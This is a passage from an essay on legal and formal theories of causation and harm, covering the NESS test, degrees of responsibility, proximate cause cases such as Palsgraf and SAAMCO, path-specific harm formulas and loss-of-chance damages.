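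The NESS test counts every pusher as a cause of the bus going over, which matches the judges' answer. Suppose it takes exactly thirteen people to push the bus over. Any one pusher, twelve of the others, the weight of the bus and the slope of the ground together form a set that is sufficient to send it over. Without her, the set has only twelve pushers and the bus stays where it is, so she is a cause. There are 50,388 ways to choose the other twelve, but the test requires only one such set.

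The result is the same for every pusher, and it would be the same if only thirteen people had turned up and each had been indispensable. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who later wrote the second harm definition with Sander Beckers, proposed a measure in 2004 that separates the two situations. As Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a person's degree of responsibility is

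1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on what that person did. A person who is not a cause has a degree of zero. With twenty pushers, seven of the others must stop before the remaining thirteen are all indispensable, so k = 7 and each pusher's degree of responsibility is 1/8. If it took fourteen people, the figure would be 1/7.

| Case | Contributors | Number that would be enough | k | Degree of responsibility |
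|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two merged fires | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Seven polluters | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Election won 11–0 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Bus, twenty pushers | 20 | 13 | 7 | 1/8 |
| Bus, thirteen pushers | 13 | 13 | 0 | 1 |

A court could not use these figures to divide compensation, because they do not add up to one. They total 2.5 for the twenty pushers and 13 for the thirteen. The measure describes how close each person was to being decisive.

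Chockler and Halpern's measure also ignores the size of a contribution. Halpern describes a voter with one vote who joins another voter with 1,000 votes, which that voter can split between candidates. The small voter's degree of responsibility for the victory is still 1/2, because a single change, an even split of the 1,000 votes, would make the one vote decisive. Under Section 36 of the Third Restatement, by contrast, a person is not liable for a trivial contribution if the harm was overdetermined, but someone who carelessly adds the straw that breaks the camel's back can be liable for the broken back. The measure also gives that straw full responsibility, a score of 1. Halpern admits that the measure is naive and suggests giving the variables weights, although someone would then have to choose them.

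Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame for people who are uncertain about the facts, which is their expected degree of responsibility. If a pusher thinks it equally likely that the bus needs thirteen or fourteen people, her degree of blame is the average of 1/8 and 1/7, or about 0.13. In a firing squad of ten with one live bullet, the marksman with the bullet bears responsibility 1 for the death and the others bear none. But if each thinks that all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern notes that a court may care more about what a doctor should have known than about what the doctor knew. If the degree of blame is calculated from what the doctor should have known, it combines factual cause with part of the question of breach.

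### What "sufficient" means

The second step of the NESS test requires a sufficient set, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, objects that nobody had defined "sufficient." He uses an example from Wright in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright answers that the poison was not a cause because the sufficient set must include Victoria being alive when the poison takes effect, but she was already dead.

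Halpern replies that poisoned tea is enough for Victoria's death without that extra condition. If she is alive when the poison takes effect, it kills her; otherwise she is already dead. He also asks where the list of conditions would end. It would have to include that Victoria is not immune to the poison, if some people are, and that nobody gave her an antidote, if there is one.

His solution uses a structural causal model. A set of events is sufficient if making those events happen produces the outcome under every combination of background factors. It is strongly sufficient if it remains sufficient when the analyst also fixes any other facts that actually held. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a strongly sufficient set of actual events that would not be strongly sufficient without it.

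In the tea example, the poison never took effect on a living Victoria. If the analyst holds that fact and the poisoned tea fixed, and supposes that Sharon does not shoot, Victoria survives. The poison is therefore not strongly sufficient for her death, whereas the shot is. The method works only if the model has a variable that distinguishes death by poison from death by shooting. Halpern compares this variable to the evidence a lawyer would need to show which of two bullets killed someone, such as which side of the body the bullet entered.

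*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) defines sufficiency one equation at a time and treats each equation in the model as a summary of causal laws. A factor is a direct cause if it is a necessary part of a set of actual values that fixes the result of one equation. It is a cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the harm. In the tea example, Victoria dies if Sharon shoots her or if the poison takes effect while she is alive. Only the shooting happened, so only the shooting is a direct cause. The equations determine which conditions are on the list, though people can still disagree about the equations.

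Tracing causation through chains of direct causes sometimes counts too many things as causes. Suppose Sharon decides not to shoot and Victoria dies of the poison. Sharon's restraint kept Victoria alive long enough for the poison to kill her, so by the chain rule, not shooting Victoria was a cause of her death. Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition avoids such results by also requiring that some alternative to the factor would not have caused the same outcome along the same chain or part of it. If Sharon had fired, she would have killed Victoria directly, adding no step to the original chain, so her restraint is not a cause. If she does fire, the alternative is not firing, which would have led to Victoria's death through the poison taking effect. That step is not in the chain from the shot to the death, so her shot remains a cause.

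### The trainee, the supervisor and the armourer

Halpern and Judea Pearl published an alternative to all these definitions in 2005. On their definition, an act is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after the analyst changes some of the other variables. With the act in place, the outcome must also still occur if the analyst makes only some of those changes, or returns variables on the path from act to outcome to their actual values.

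In a preemption case that Beckers discusses, a trainee assassin shoots and kills the victim, but his supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost his nerve. The victim's death therefore does not depend on the trainee's shot, but all three definitions count the shot as a cause.

Now suppose the trainee freezes and the supervisor shoots the victim. Her shot is a but-for cause, but Beckers points out that it is not a cause under Halpern's version of NESS. In this model the victim dies whatever the trainee does, so the empty set is already sufficient for the death and the shot adds nothing. If the modeller allows for the possibility that the trainee fires and misses, the empty set is no longer sufficient and the supervisor becomes a cause again, but whether she killed the victim should not depend on that modelling choice. Halpern himself suspects that requiring sufficiency under every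 background is too demanding. Under that requirement, if bad weather could have cancelled an election, for example, no vote counts as a cause of the result, even when the weather was fine.

The Halpern–Pearl definition can wrongly count a third person's act as a cause. Beckers states the problem only in equations, but they fit a story in which an armourer loads the trainee's gun, the trainee freezes, and the supervisor kills the victim with her own gun. The definition lets the analyst suppose that the trainee fired. The supervisor would then have held back, and the death would have depended on the trainee's gun being loaded. The definition therefore counts the armourer's loading of the gun as a cause of death, although nobody fired it.

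| | Halpern–Pearl (2005) | Halpern's NESS | Beckers's Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee's shot, when he fires | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Supervisor's shot, when he freezes | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Loading the trainee's gun, when he freezes | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

Halpern and Pearl had already revised their definition to exclude a similar loader. In that case the second killer acts independently, so the analyst has to remove him from the scenario explicitly, and the check then shows that the prisoner would have lived. In the armourer's case the supervisor automatically holds back once the trainee fires, so the check does not rule out the armourer as a cause. Beckers's definition does best in this comparison, and it matches the ordinary view that an unfired gun did not kill anyone.

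The harm definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern uses a later version of Halpern's account, in which the analyst may hold other variables only at their actual values. In the case of the merged fires, the house still burns if the analyst removes the railway's fire and holds the other fire as it was. Neither fire is a cause by itself, and only the two together are. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues also gives zero harm for each fire, because the house burns under the default action. Applied to one fire at a time, both definitions therefore imply that it did the householder no harm. The NESS test and the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition avoid this problem.

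### When two people both fail to act

Overdetermination can also involve omissions. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), an Alabama case, a company rented out a car whose brakes did not work, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing them would have made a difference on its own. The court held that the company's negligence was not a cause. Wright lists similar decisions about a hotel that had no fire escape and a guest who never looked for one, and about a manufacturer that gave poor instructions and an installer who never read them.

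These decisions fit a wider pattern. Moore reports that courts usually impose liability for overdetermined acts but usually do not for overdetermined omissions.

The NESS test does not obviously explain the brakes case. If braking requires both a pressed pedal and working brakes, then a driver's failure to press the pedal is enough to prevent braking, and so is a defect in the brakes. The version of NESS that Beckers sets out therefore makes both failures causes. Wright argued in 1985 that only the driver's failure was a cause. David Fischer, another tort scholar, objected that a reader could reverse Wright's explanation by swapping the two omissions, and concluded that such cases depend on policy. Wright later conceded that the reversal seemed possible.

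Wright's later answer depends on the order in which things work. Brakes do nothing until somebody presses the pedal, and nobody did, so their condition had no effect. He contrasts this with an example from Hart and Honoré in which two people must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire, and neither does. Neither switch depends on the other, so both omissions are causes.

A modeller can reproduce Wright's answer by adding a variable for the event that the driver presses the pedal and the brakes fail. The car then hits the pedestrian if the driver does not press the pedal or if that event occurs. Only the first condition was met, so the company's omission is not a cause. But a modeller could get the opposite answer by adding a variable for the event that the brakes work and the driver does not press the pedal. Wright's variable is better because it follows the mechanism of the car, in which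 the pedal moves before the brakes do anything, though the equations alone give no reason to prefer it.

Another difficulty is that a causation test can count too many omissions as causes. Halpern describes a sick patient in a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to him and forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, and if the model includes them, the 2005 definition counts each of their omissions as a cause. Halpern therefore ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores alternatives less normal than what happened. Doctors normally treat only their own patients, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. A court would reach this result by asking who had a duty to treat the patient. Halpern acknowledges that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking, and he suggests legal standards as one source of norms.

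### The drowning soldier

In the drowning-soldier example from Richens and colleagues, one of two enemy sharpshooters kills the soldier whether or not the officer attempts a rescue. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition still counts the officer's inaction as a cause of death. Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition does too, because his inaction led to the death through one sharpshooter, while a rescue attempt would have led to it through the other.

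The trainee assassin's case is similar, except that he acted. His victim would also have died if he had behaved properly, because a supervisor stood ready to shoot, but few people would excuse him for that reason. On Moore's account, a court would probably not hold the officer responsible, even if he had a duty to attempt a rescue. Neither harm definition reproduces this difference. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition counts both men as causes of death, and the basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm for both.

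There is good reason to treat the two men differently. The trainee's bullet killed the victim, which connects the trainee to the death whatever the supervisor would have done. No comparable process connects the officer to the soldier. Mill made this point, in a passage Wright quotes, about a sentry who leaves his post before a surprise attack. The sentry's absence is only the lack of something that might have prevented the attack, and does not produce it. An omission therefore matters because the missing action would have helped. A rescue attempt would not have helped the soldier, just as prompt treatment would not have saved Mr Barnett.

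This reasoning fails in the case of the two switches. Each person can say that turning off their switch would have achieved nothing because the other person left theirs on. If a court accepts both excuses, the owner of the burned building can recover damages from neither of them, although the building would be intact if both had done their duty. That is as hard to defend as letting both defendants escape liability in *Kingston*. So the legal asymmetry is principled when an omission would have made no difference even if everyone else with a duty to the victim had fulfilled it, but not when each defendant's only excuse is another defendant's breach.

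One remedy would be to test such omissions together by asking whether the harm would have happened if everyone with a duty to the victim had fulfilled it. The two people at the switches would then be responsible for the fire. The officer would not be responsible for the soldier's death, because enemy sharpshooters have no duty to spare the soldier. The rule would also make the rental company responsible in the brakes case, contrary to the court's decision, unless judges kept Wright's point about the order in which brakes work. The pedestrian needs the rule less, because the driver can be liable under Wright's approach.

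Richens and colleagues give no rule for choosing which causal paths to count, and the distinction between acts and omissions could also help here. For a harmful act, the analyst would hold fixed what a backup, such as the supervisor, actually did. For an omission, the analyst would let everyone respond as if the omitted action had been taken. If death is worth 0 and survival is worth 1, the trainee's harm is then 1 and the officer's is 0, consistent with the law. The rule does not help with merged fires, because the other fire burns the house whichever paths the analyst counts. For those cases, a definition of harm still needs a test that considers sets of causes, as NESS does.

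## Proximate cause and the limits of responsibility

The but-for test and the NESS test both count far too many things as causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore notes that England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on oxygen in the air, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity. If omissions count, it also depended on Martian spaceships not helping the Spanish.

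Courts use rules of proximate cause to narrow the list of causes, but they have never settled on one test. According to Moore, they describe a proximate cause as direct, foreseeable, not remote or not coincidental, often treating these terms as synonyms, though their decisions show that they are not. Under some older rules, courts did not try to trace causes at all. The American "first house rule," for example, required a railroad whose sparks burned down a town to pay only for the houses that the sparks themselves had lit. Courts openly defended the rule as a way to protect a young industry.

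### Foreseeability

The most familiar limit is foreseeability: a defendant is liable only for harm that a reasonable person in the same position could have foreseen. The standard American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railroad guards were helping a man onto a moving train when they knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, rejected her claim because nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone standing so far away. He treated this as a question of duty, so he did not rule on proximate cause. Judge Andrews dissented. He thought proximate cause was the real issue and would have let her recover damages.

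English law took its rule from an Australian case. A ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding set it alight, and a wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held that they were therefore not liable for the fire. The owners of two damaged ships later sued over the same fire and won, because their evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire and would have had no good reason to ignore it.

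Moore objects that foreseeability is often redundant. A court that has found a defendant careless has already decided that some harm was foreseeable, so asking about the same harm again adds nothing. The question is useful only when a different harm occurred, and the court must then decide how closely that harm matches the one the defendant should have foreseen. Courts also make a large exception for a defendant who carelessly hits someone with an abnormally thin skull, who is liable for the full injury, however unforeseeable it was.

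### The risk rule

Section 29 of the Third Restatement directly addresses the problem of matching harm to risk by limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct tortious. In an example that Moore takes from the First Restatement, someone carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin. The can does not explode, but it cuts a man's toe and he bleeds to death. Dropping the can was careless because it might explode, so his death from bleeding is outside that risk.

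The rule fits Learned Hand's formula, because a defendant must pay only for the harms that made the precaution worth taking. For the trampoline's owners, those harms were crashes rather than lightning strikes.

Moore thinks the rule leaves out much of what courts do. It does not easily explain the thin-skull cases, and it takes no account of how a harm came about. He imagines a man who plants a bomb at a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard. The man lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger then relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. The guard dies just as the bomber foresaw, but under the usual doctrine the bomber did not legally cause the death.

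### Directness, coincidence and the acts of other people

Before *The Wagon Mound*, English courts asked whether a harm was direct. In *Re Polemis* (1921), workers dropped a plank into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The Court of Appeal held their employers liable although nobody could have expected a spark. A direct cause does not have to be close in time or space. As Moore explains, the chain of causes can be long, provided no "intervening" cause breaks it.

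Hart and Honoré identified two kinds of event that break a chain: coincidences and the free, informed acts of other people.

A coincidence is an extremely unusual combination of events. In the Massachusetts case *Denny v. New York Central Railroad* (1859), a railroad's carelessness delayed a train, which was hit by a flood much later and further down the line. The delay was a but-for cause of the damage, but a delay is as likely to keep a train out of a flood as to put it in one. The same reasoning applies to *Berry*, in which a falling tree hit a speeding train. A coincidence does not protect a defendant who deliberately exploits it, and an abnormality that existed before the defendant acted, such as a thin skull, does not count as a coincidence.

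For a later human act to break the chain, Moore lists these conditions. The other person must:

- act after the defendant, rather than alongside;
- make a significant causal contribution to the harm;
- act from a motive that the defendant did not supply;
- be highly culpable, usually by intending the harm and sometimes by being reckless about it, since carelessness is not enough;
- move voluntarily, and so not be asleep, hypnotised or in shock;
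- be free of coercion by threats, natural necessity or legal duty;
- be a responsible agent, and so not be very young, insane or very drunk.

Whether an AI system could meet the last condition is a matter for a later section.

*Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) takes from the realist literature two old American decisions that show how much culpability matters. An Illinois court held a village liable for a dangerous excavation after someone carelessly forced the claimant into it. An Indiana court found a town not liable when someone had pushed the claimant in on purpose. The risk rule alone does not explain the difference, because the danger of an open excavation is that people will fall in.

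### The mountaineer's knee

English courts further limit the liability of professionals who give bad advice. The limit comes from *South Australia Asset Management Corp v York Montague* (*SAAMCO*), a House of Lords decision about careless property valuations. *Limits of Damages for Negligent Valuations* quotes the example Lord Hoffmann used to explain it. A mountaineer is worried about his knee before a difficult climb, and a doctor examines it carelessly and pronounces it fit. The mountaineer goes on the expedition, which he would have skipped had he known the truth, and suffers an injury that is a foreseeable result of mountaineering but has nothing to do with his knee.

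Suppose the injury comes from an avalanche. The doctor's carelessness is a but-for cause of it, and avalanches are foreseeable on mountains. Lord Hoffmann nevertheless concluded that the doctor was not liable, because the injury would have occurred even if the advice had been correct.

| | Avalanche | Fall when the knee gives way |
|---|---|---|
| What happened: bad knee, doctor passes it | Injured | Injured |
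| Change the advice: bad knee, doctor says so | Stays at home, unhurt | Stays at home, unhurt |
| Change the knee: sound knee, doctor passes it | Climbs, injured | Climbs, unhurt |

The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the doctor had described the knee correctly. Lord Hoffmann instead compares it with what would have happened if the knee had been as the doctor described it. Under his comparison, only the fall depends on what the doctor got wrong.

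The same comparison can be used to divide a loss. Suppose a valuer says a building is worth £5 million when it is worth £3 million, and a bank lends £4 million that it would otherwise have kept. The market price falls by £2 million, the borrower repays nothing, and the bank sells the building for £1 million, losing £3 million. If the building had really been worth £5 million, it would have sold for £3 million after the same fall, and the bank would still have lost £1 million. The valuer is therefore responsible for the other £2 million.

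The comparison can also mislead. Suppose the bad knee delays the mountaineer, and with a sound knee he would have left the slope before the avalanche. The comparison then suggests that the doctor is liable. That seems right if the knee doubled his time on dangerous ground, but wrong if it only made him start an hour late, because an hour's delay could just as easily have saved him.

In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), the UK Supreme Court reduced the comparison from *SAAMCO* to a cross-check. Under the lead judgment, courts should ask what risk the duty was supposed to guard against, judged by the purpose of the advice, and whether the loss came from that risk. They should not treat *SAAMCO*'s distinction between "advice" and "information" as a rigid rule.

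The building society had bought interest rate swaps, contracts meant to protect it against changes in the cost of borrowing. Its auditors had carelessly advised that it could use an accounting method that hid swings in the value of these contracts. When the auditors discovered the mistake, the society had too little capital to satisfy its regulator, and it paid more than £32 million to end the swaps early. Two lower courts had held that this loss fell outside the auditors' duty. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the society had wanted the advice to find out whether it could run this business within the capital rules. The court halved the damages because the society had also been careless.

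*Khan v Meadows*, decided the same day, is closer to the mountaineer. Ms Meadows asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and a doctor carelessly led her to believe that she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and unrelated autism. Had she known the truth, she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy, so the mistake was a but-for cause of the costs of both conditions. The trial judge awarded both, an agreed £9 million according to the case summary *Khan v Meadows*. The Court of Appeal called the autism "a coincidental injury," as Parklane Plowden's *Scope of Duty of Care* reports, and the Supreme Court agreed that the doctor was responsible only for the costs of haemophilia. If the advice had been true and she had not carried the gene, the boy would still have been born with autism.

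### Causation or policy

The judges in these two cases agreed on the results but not on what kind of rule they were applying. Lord Leggatt looked for a causal connection between the loss and whatever made the advice wrong. Lord Burrows thought the rule rested on a policy of allocating risk fairly between the parties. Lawyers have disagreed for a century about whether rules like this one rest on causation or policy.

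Andrews argued in his *Palsgraf* dissent that proximate cause rests on policy. He wrote that the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point," and he called this practical politics. The American legal realists, including Leon Green, went further and argued that judges first decide who should pay and then call that person's conduct the proximate cause.

Knobe and Shapiro give a good example in *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928). A New York shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old and refused to take it back when the boy's mother objected, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it, and while he and a friend were shooting at a target, a shot blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper liable because his "active force" had not yet "come to rest." It took this test from the scholar Joseph Beale, who had said that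 if an explosive passes through an adult's hands to a child, whoever first supplied it is not the proximate cause of what the child does. Since the court used Beale's test and reached the opposite result, it is hard to believe that the test decided the case.

The risk rule explains the decision better, since such sales are banned to prevent injuries of this kind. But applying the rule requires asking why the conduct was wrong, which supports the realists' view that the inquiry is about more than causation.

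The best argument against treating proximate cause as a label for a judge's policy preferences starts from the purpose of tort law. Moore argues that if the law exists to make people repair harm they have caused, its test must identify who really caused the harm, which such a label cannot do. Hart and Honoré add evidence from ordinary speech, where people also treat deliberate acts and coincidences as the points where one person's responsibility ends. Many court decisions follow the same pattern.

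Knobe and Shapiro think both sides have part of the answer. They rely on experiments such as one by Knobe and Ben Fraser. Participants read about a philosophy department that lets administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but tells professors to buy their own. In practice, both groups take them. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. She would have had one if either of them had held back. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

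Knobe and Shapiro propose that people pick out whatever was abnormal as the cause, whereas a realist could say that people blame the professor and adjust their view of causation to match. In Knobe and Shapiro's theory, people's idea of "normal" blends what is common with what is right. When researchers asked people for a normal amount of television to watch in a day, they gave a figure between the average and the ideal. The theory also explains causal judgments where nothing deserves praise or blame, such as crediting a good mood to sunshine and not to oxygen. On this account, a judge first decides whether the conduct was wrong, then whether it was a proximate cause, and then whether the defendant should pay. The reasoning is not circular because the first and last judgments are different.

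This is a plausible account of how judges think, and it explains *Henningsen* without supposing that the court hid its reasons. But the experiments measure how strongly lay people regard something as a cause, while a court must answer yes or no. They also cannot show that judges ought to reason this way. Wright wants courts to separate questions of fact and value, and a designer of a formal definition has a strong reason to agree with him. A formula built to match people's causal intuitions would also include their views about right and wrong, without showing where.

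### Harm along selected paths

The closest formal counterpart to proximate cause is the path-specific harm of Richens and colleagues. Their basic formula changes the action to the default and lets every consequence follow. The path-specific version lets the change travel only along causal paths that the analyst has chosen:

h_g = E[max(0, U(default, along paths g) − U(actual))], given what was observed.

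Where a path is left out, the next variable on it behaves as if the action had not changed.

In one example, Bob has $2. Alice, a thief, notices that Eve, a better thief, is about to take all of it, so Alice takes $1 first. Eve gives up because Bob is now on his guard. Bob's utility is the number of dollars he has left, and the default is that Alice does not rob him.

| Paths counted | What happens under the default | Bob is left with | Harm |
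|---|---|---|---|
| All | Eve takes $2 | $0 | max(0, 0 − 1) = 0 |
| All except the path through Eve | Eve still does nothing | $2 | max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 |

Counting every causal path makes Alice's theft harmless and gives it a benefit of $1. Leaving out the path through Eve gives a harm of $1, which matches the ordinary view that Alice robbed her victim.

Richens and colleagues then change the story but keep the same equations and numbers. Eve has captured Bob and will torture him to death. Alice cannot stop her, but shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Survival is worth 2, a painless death 1 and death by torture 0. Here the researchers prefer to count all paths, because Alice fired in order to change what Eve would do. By this measure, Alice did Bob no harm.

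Beckers and colleagues criticise this freedom to choose paths and ask for a more principled way of choosing. Their own definition treats the two stories alike. If the default utility is 2, Alice harms Bob in both stories but does not "strictly" harm him in either, because the alternative would have been worse.

### Choosing paths by legal rules

The risk rule can provide a principle for choosing which causal paths to count in cases like the mountaineer's. The doctor's advice leads to the climb, which can lead to injury through a failing knee or an avalanche. An analyst who counts only paths through the risk that the duty covers assigns a harm of 1 to the fall caused by the knee and 0 to the avalanche, which matches Lord Hoffmann's conclusion. In *Khan v Meadows*, the same rule includes the path from the birth to the costs of haemophilia but excludes the path to the costs of autism.

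The risk rule is less helpful with the two thieves because it sorts harms that occurred, while the puzzle about Alice is whether to give her credit for a theft that did not occur. The law on intervening acts is more promising. Richens and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which an analyst can find how harmful an action is in itself by leaving out causal paths that run through other agents.

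We can test that suggestion on cases from earlier sections, counting the loss in each as 1. We also add *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English case in which a decorator went out and left a client's house unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery, and the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable.

| Case | Count all paths | Leave out other people's acts | Leave out only their deliberate harm | Same, unless the duty was to prevent that harm |
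|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob before Eve can | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trainee assassin shoots, with a supervisor ready | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Officer does not attempt to rescue the soldier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Employer provides no safety belt, and the worker would have worn one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decorator leaves the door unlocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice shoots Bob before Eve can torture him | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

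Leaving out everyone else's acts is a mistake in the safety-belt case. The worker actually wore no belt, so the formula treats him as not wearing one even if the employer provides it. Moore's conditions avoid this mistake because a worker who puts on a belt is not a culpable intervener. The decorator's case also needs the risk rule, because people lock doors to keep thieves out. With both rules, the last column gives the legally expected answer in the first five cases.

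The combined rule also separates the trainee from the officer without treating acts and omissions differently, as the previous section proposed. The supervisor never fired, so holding her conduct fixed lets the trainee's victim live. One of the sharpshooters fired, so holding both sharpshooters' conduct fixed leaves the soldier dead even if the officer attempts a rescue.

No rule about Eve's conduct can give different answers for the theft and the mercy killing, because she acts freely and wrongfully in both. The relevant difference is Alice's reason for acting. It is better to record a harm of 1 in each story and ask separately whether it was justified. Richens and colleagues accept that the shot was directly harmful, and the law treats justification as a separate question. Moore reports that the law sometimes allows a balance-of-evils defence when a defendant only hastened a harm that was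 about to happen anyway.

The combined rule answers much of the objection by Beckers and colleagues. An analyst must still state the duty's purpose, but can do so before calculating anything, and others can dispute that statement.

The formula does not reproduce every legal decision about intervening acts. When someone deliberately pushes a person into a hole dug by a town, the injury requires both the push and the hole. Removing the hole prevents the injury even if the analyst holds the push fixed, so the town still counts as having done harm under the formula. The relit bomb has the same structure. To match the law in these cases, the analyst would also have to leave out the path from the defendant's contribution to the injury whenever that path needs another person's deliberate wrong to complete it.

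## Loss of chance and liability for added risk

Rules of proximate cause matter only to a claimant who has already proved factual cause, and many patients cannot. Suppose a hundred people each have a 51% chance of surviving cancer with proper care, but careless doctors destroy that chance and all hundred die. Every family can show that proper care would probably have saved the patient, so every family recovers full damages, although 49 of the patients would have died anyway. If the chance had been 49%, no family would recover anything, although carelessness would have killed 49 people. Chief Justice Marshall uses the same two percentages to criticize this all-or-nothing rule in the Massachusetts case *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008).

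The loss of chance doctrine avoids this jump by treating a reduced probability of a good outcome as damage and compensating it in proportion. Many American states accept the doctrine for medical negligence, but the English courts have refused to.

### A boy's hip and a missed cancer

In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a thirteen-year-old boy fell out of a tree and injured his hip. The hospital missed the fracture for five days, and the joint suffered permanent damage because its blood supply had failed. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the fall had already made this damage inevitable. He awarded £11,500, a quarter of full damages, for the lost 25% chance of recovery. The House of Lords overturned the award. It treated whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint as a question of past fact. Since they probably had not, it reasoned that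 the boy already had no chance of recovery when he reached the hospital.

Malcolm Gregg, the claimant in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), showed his doctor a lump under his arm, and the doctor carelessly dismissed it as harmless fatty tissue. It was cancer, and treatment began nine months late. The parties agreed that the delay had cut his chance of surviving ten years without disease from 42% to 25%. On appeal, the judges rejected his claim by three votes to two.

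Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought the loss of a 45% chance of recovery was as real as the loss of a 55% chance. He reasoned that a doctor's duty to improve the patient's prospects would be empty if it carried no remedy whenever those prospects were below 50%. He distinguished *Hotson* because the state of the boy's hip on arrival determined what treatment could achieve, whereas even the best description of Mr Gregg's cancer at his first visit would have given doctors only a percentage chance of recovery.

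Lord Hoffmann replied that Mr Gregg's disease also had a determinate cause, perhaps in his genes, and that the law deals with ignorance of causes through the burden of proof. He added that the boy had, if anything, the stronger grievance, because the hospital's failure to examine him properly was the only reason he lacked proof.

Lord Hoffmann was right about the distinction. A structural causal model represents both cases the same way, with an unobserved background factor that determines the outcome. This shows that neither patient lost a chance in any physical sense, but not that either should be denied compensation. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues also assumes that background facts determine every outcome, yet it returns a fraction when the evidence leaves those facts uncertain.

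Baroness Hale, who voted with the majority, had a more practical objection. If losing a leg is worth £100,000, a claimant who probably lost the leg through negligence now receives the full amount. If the law paid for lost chances instead, a claimant whose chance of keeping the leg had been 90% would receive £90,000, and one whose chance had been 20% would receive £20,000. Claimants would want the old rule when their chances had been good and the new one when they had been poor, which she described as "heads you lose everything, tails I win something." If courts applied the new rule to everyone, many claimants who now recover in full would get less. She thought the problems caused by the change would outweigh its benefits.

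### Chances that depend on someone else

English courts award damages for some lost chances. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman won damages because the organiser of a beauty contest had wrongly deprived her of the chance to compete for one of twelve prizes. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a client lost the opportunity to negotiate a better bargain because of a solicitor's negligence, though nobody could be sure the other side would have agreed to one.

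In *Allied Maples*, the Court of Appeal required the client to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have asked for better terms, but only a substantial chance that the other side would have agreed. The court would then value that chance. Suppose better terms were worth £100,000, the client would have asked for them with probability 60%, and the other side would have agreed with probability 40% if asked. The court treats the request as certain and awards £40,000. If the first probability were 45%, it would award nothing. Multiplying the £100,000 by both probabilities would instead give £24,000 in the first case and £18,000 in the second.

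One explanation is that people choose freely, whereas a tumour follows causal laws. Lord Hoffmann thought this might be part of the answer but not all of it, because courts do decide what a person would probably have done when that person is the claimant, as with the worker who would not have worn a safety belt. He concluded that courts treat claimants and third parties differently for reasons of policy. He also pointed out that most of the successful claims concerned money, where a chance can resemble property, such as a lottery ticket.

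Lord Nicholls had good reason to find it odd that a client can recover damages for a lost chance to make money when a patient cannot recover for a lost chance to live. A lottery ticket can be sold before the draw, unlike a 42% chance of surviving cancer, but the rule is still easier to defend as a limit on the cost of litigation than as an account of what the client and the patient have lost.

### How American courts price a chance

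Washington's Supreme Court allowed a loss-of-chance claim to proceed in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), in which a late diagnosis had reduced a cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) cites a 2015 count in which 24 states had adopted some version of the loss-of-chance doctrine and 17 had rejected it.

Massachusetts adopted the loss-of-chance doctrine in *Matsuyama*. A doctor had repeatedly treated Kimiyoshi Matsuyama's stomach complaints as minor without ordering the tests that could have found his cancer. The jury valued his death at $875,000 and found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began. It awarded 37.5% of $875,000, or $328,125, plus a separate sum for pain and suffering.

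The court's general formula for damages is

D × (P − R),

where D is the full value of the loss, P is the chance of survival before the negligence, and R is the chance that remained after it. In the court's own example, the death is worth $600,000 and the chance falls from 45% to 15%, so the family receives 30% of $600,000, or $180,000.

This formula pays too little whenever some patients survive the negligence. Of a hundred patients in the court's example, 55 would die even with proper care and 85 die with careless treatment. Carelessness therefore costs 30 lives, worth $18 million. But only the 85 bereaved families can sue, and at $180,000 each they receive $15.3 million. To make the totals match, each family should receive 30/85 of the full value, or about $211,765. The general formula is

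D × (P − R)/(1 − R).

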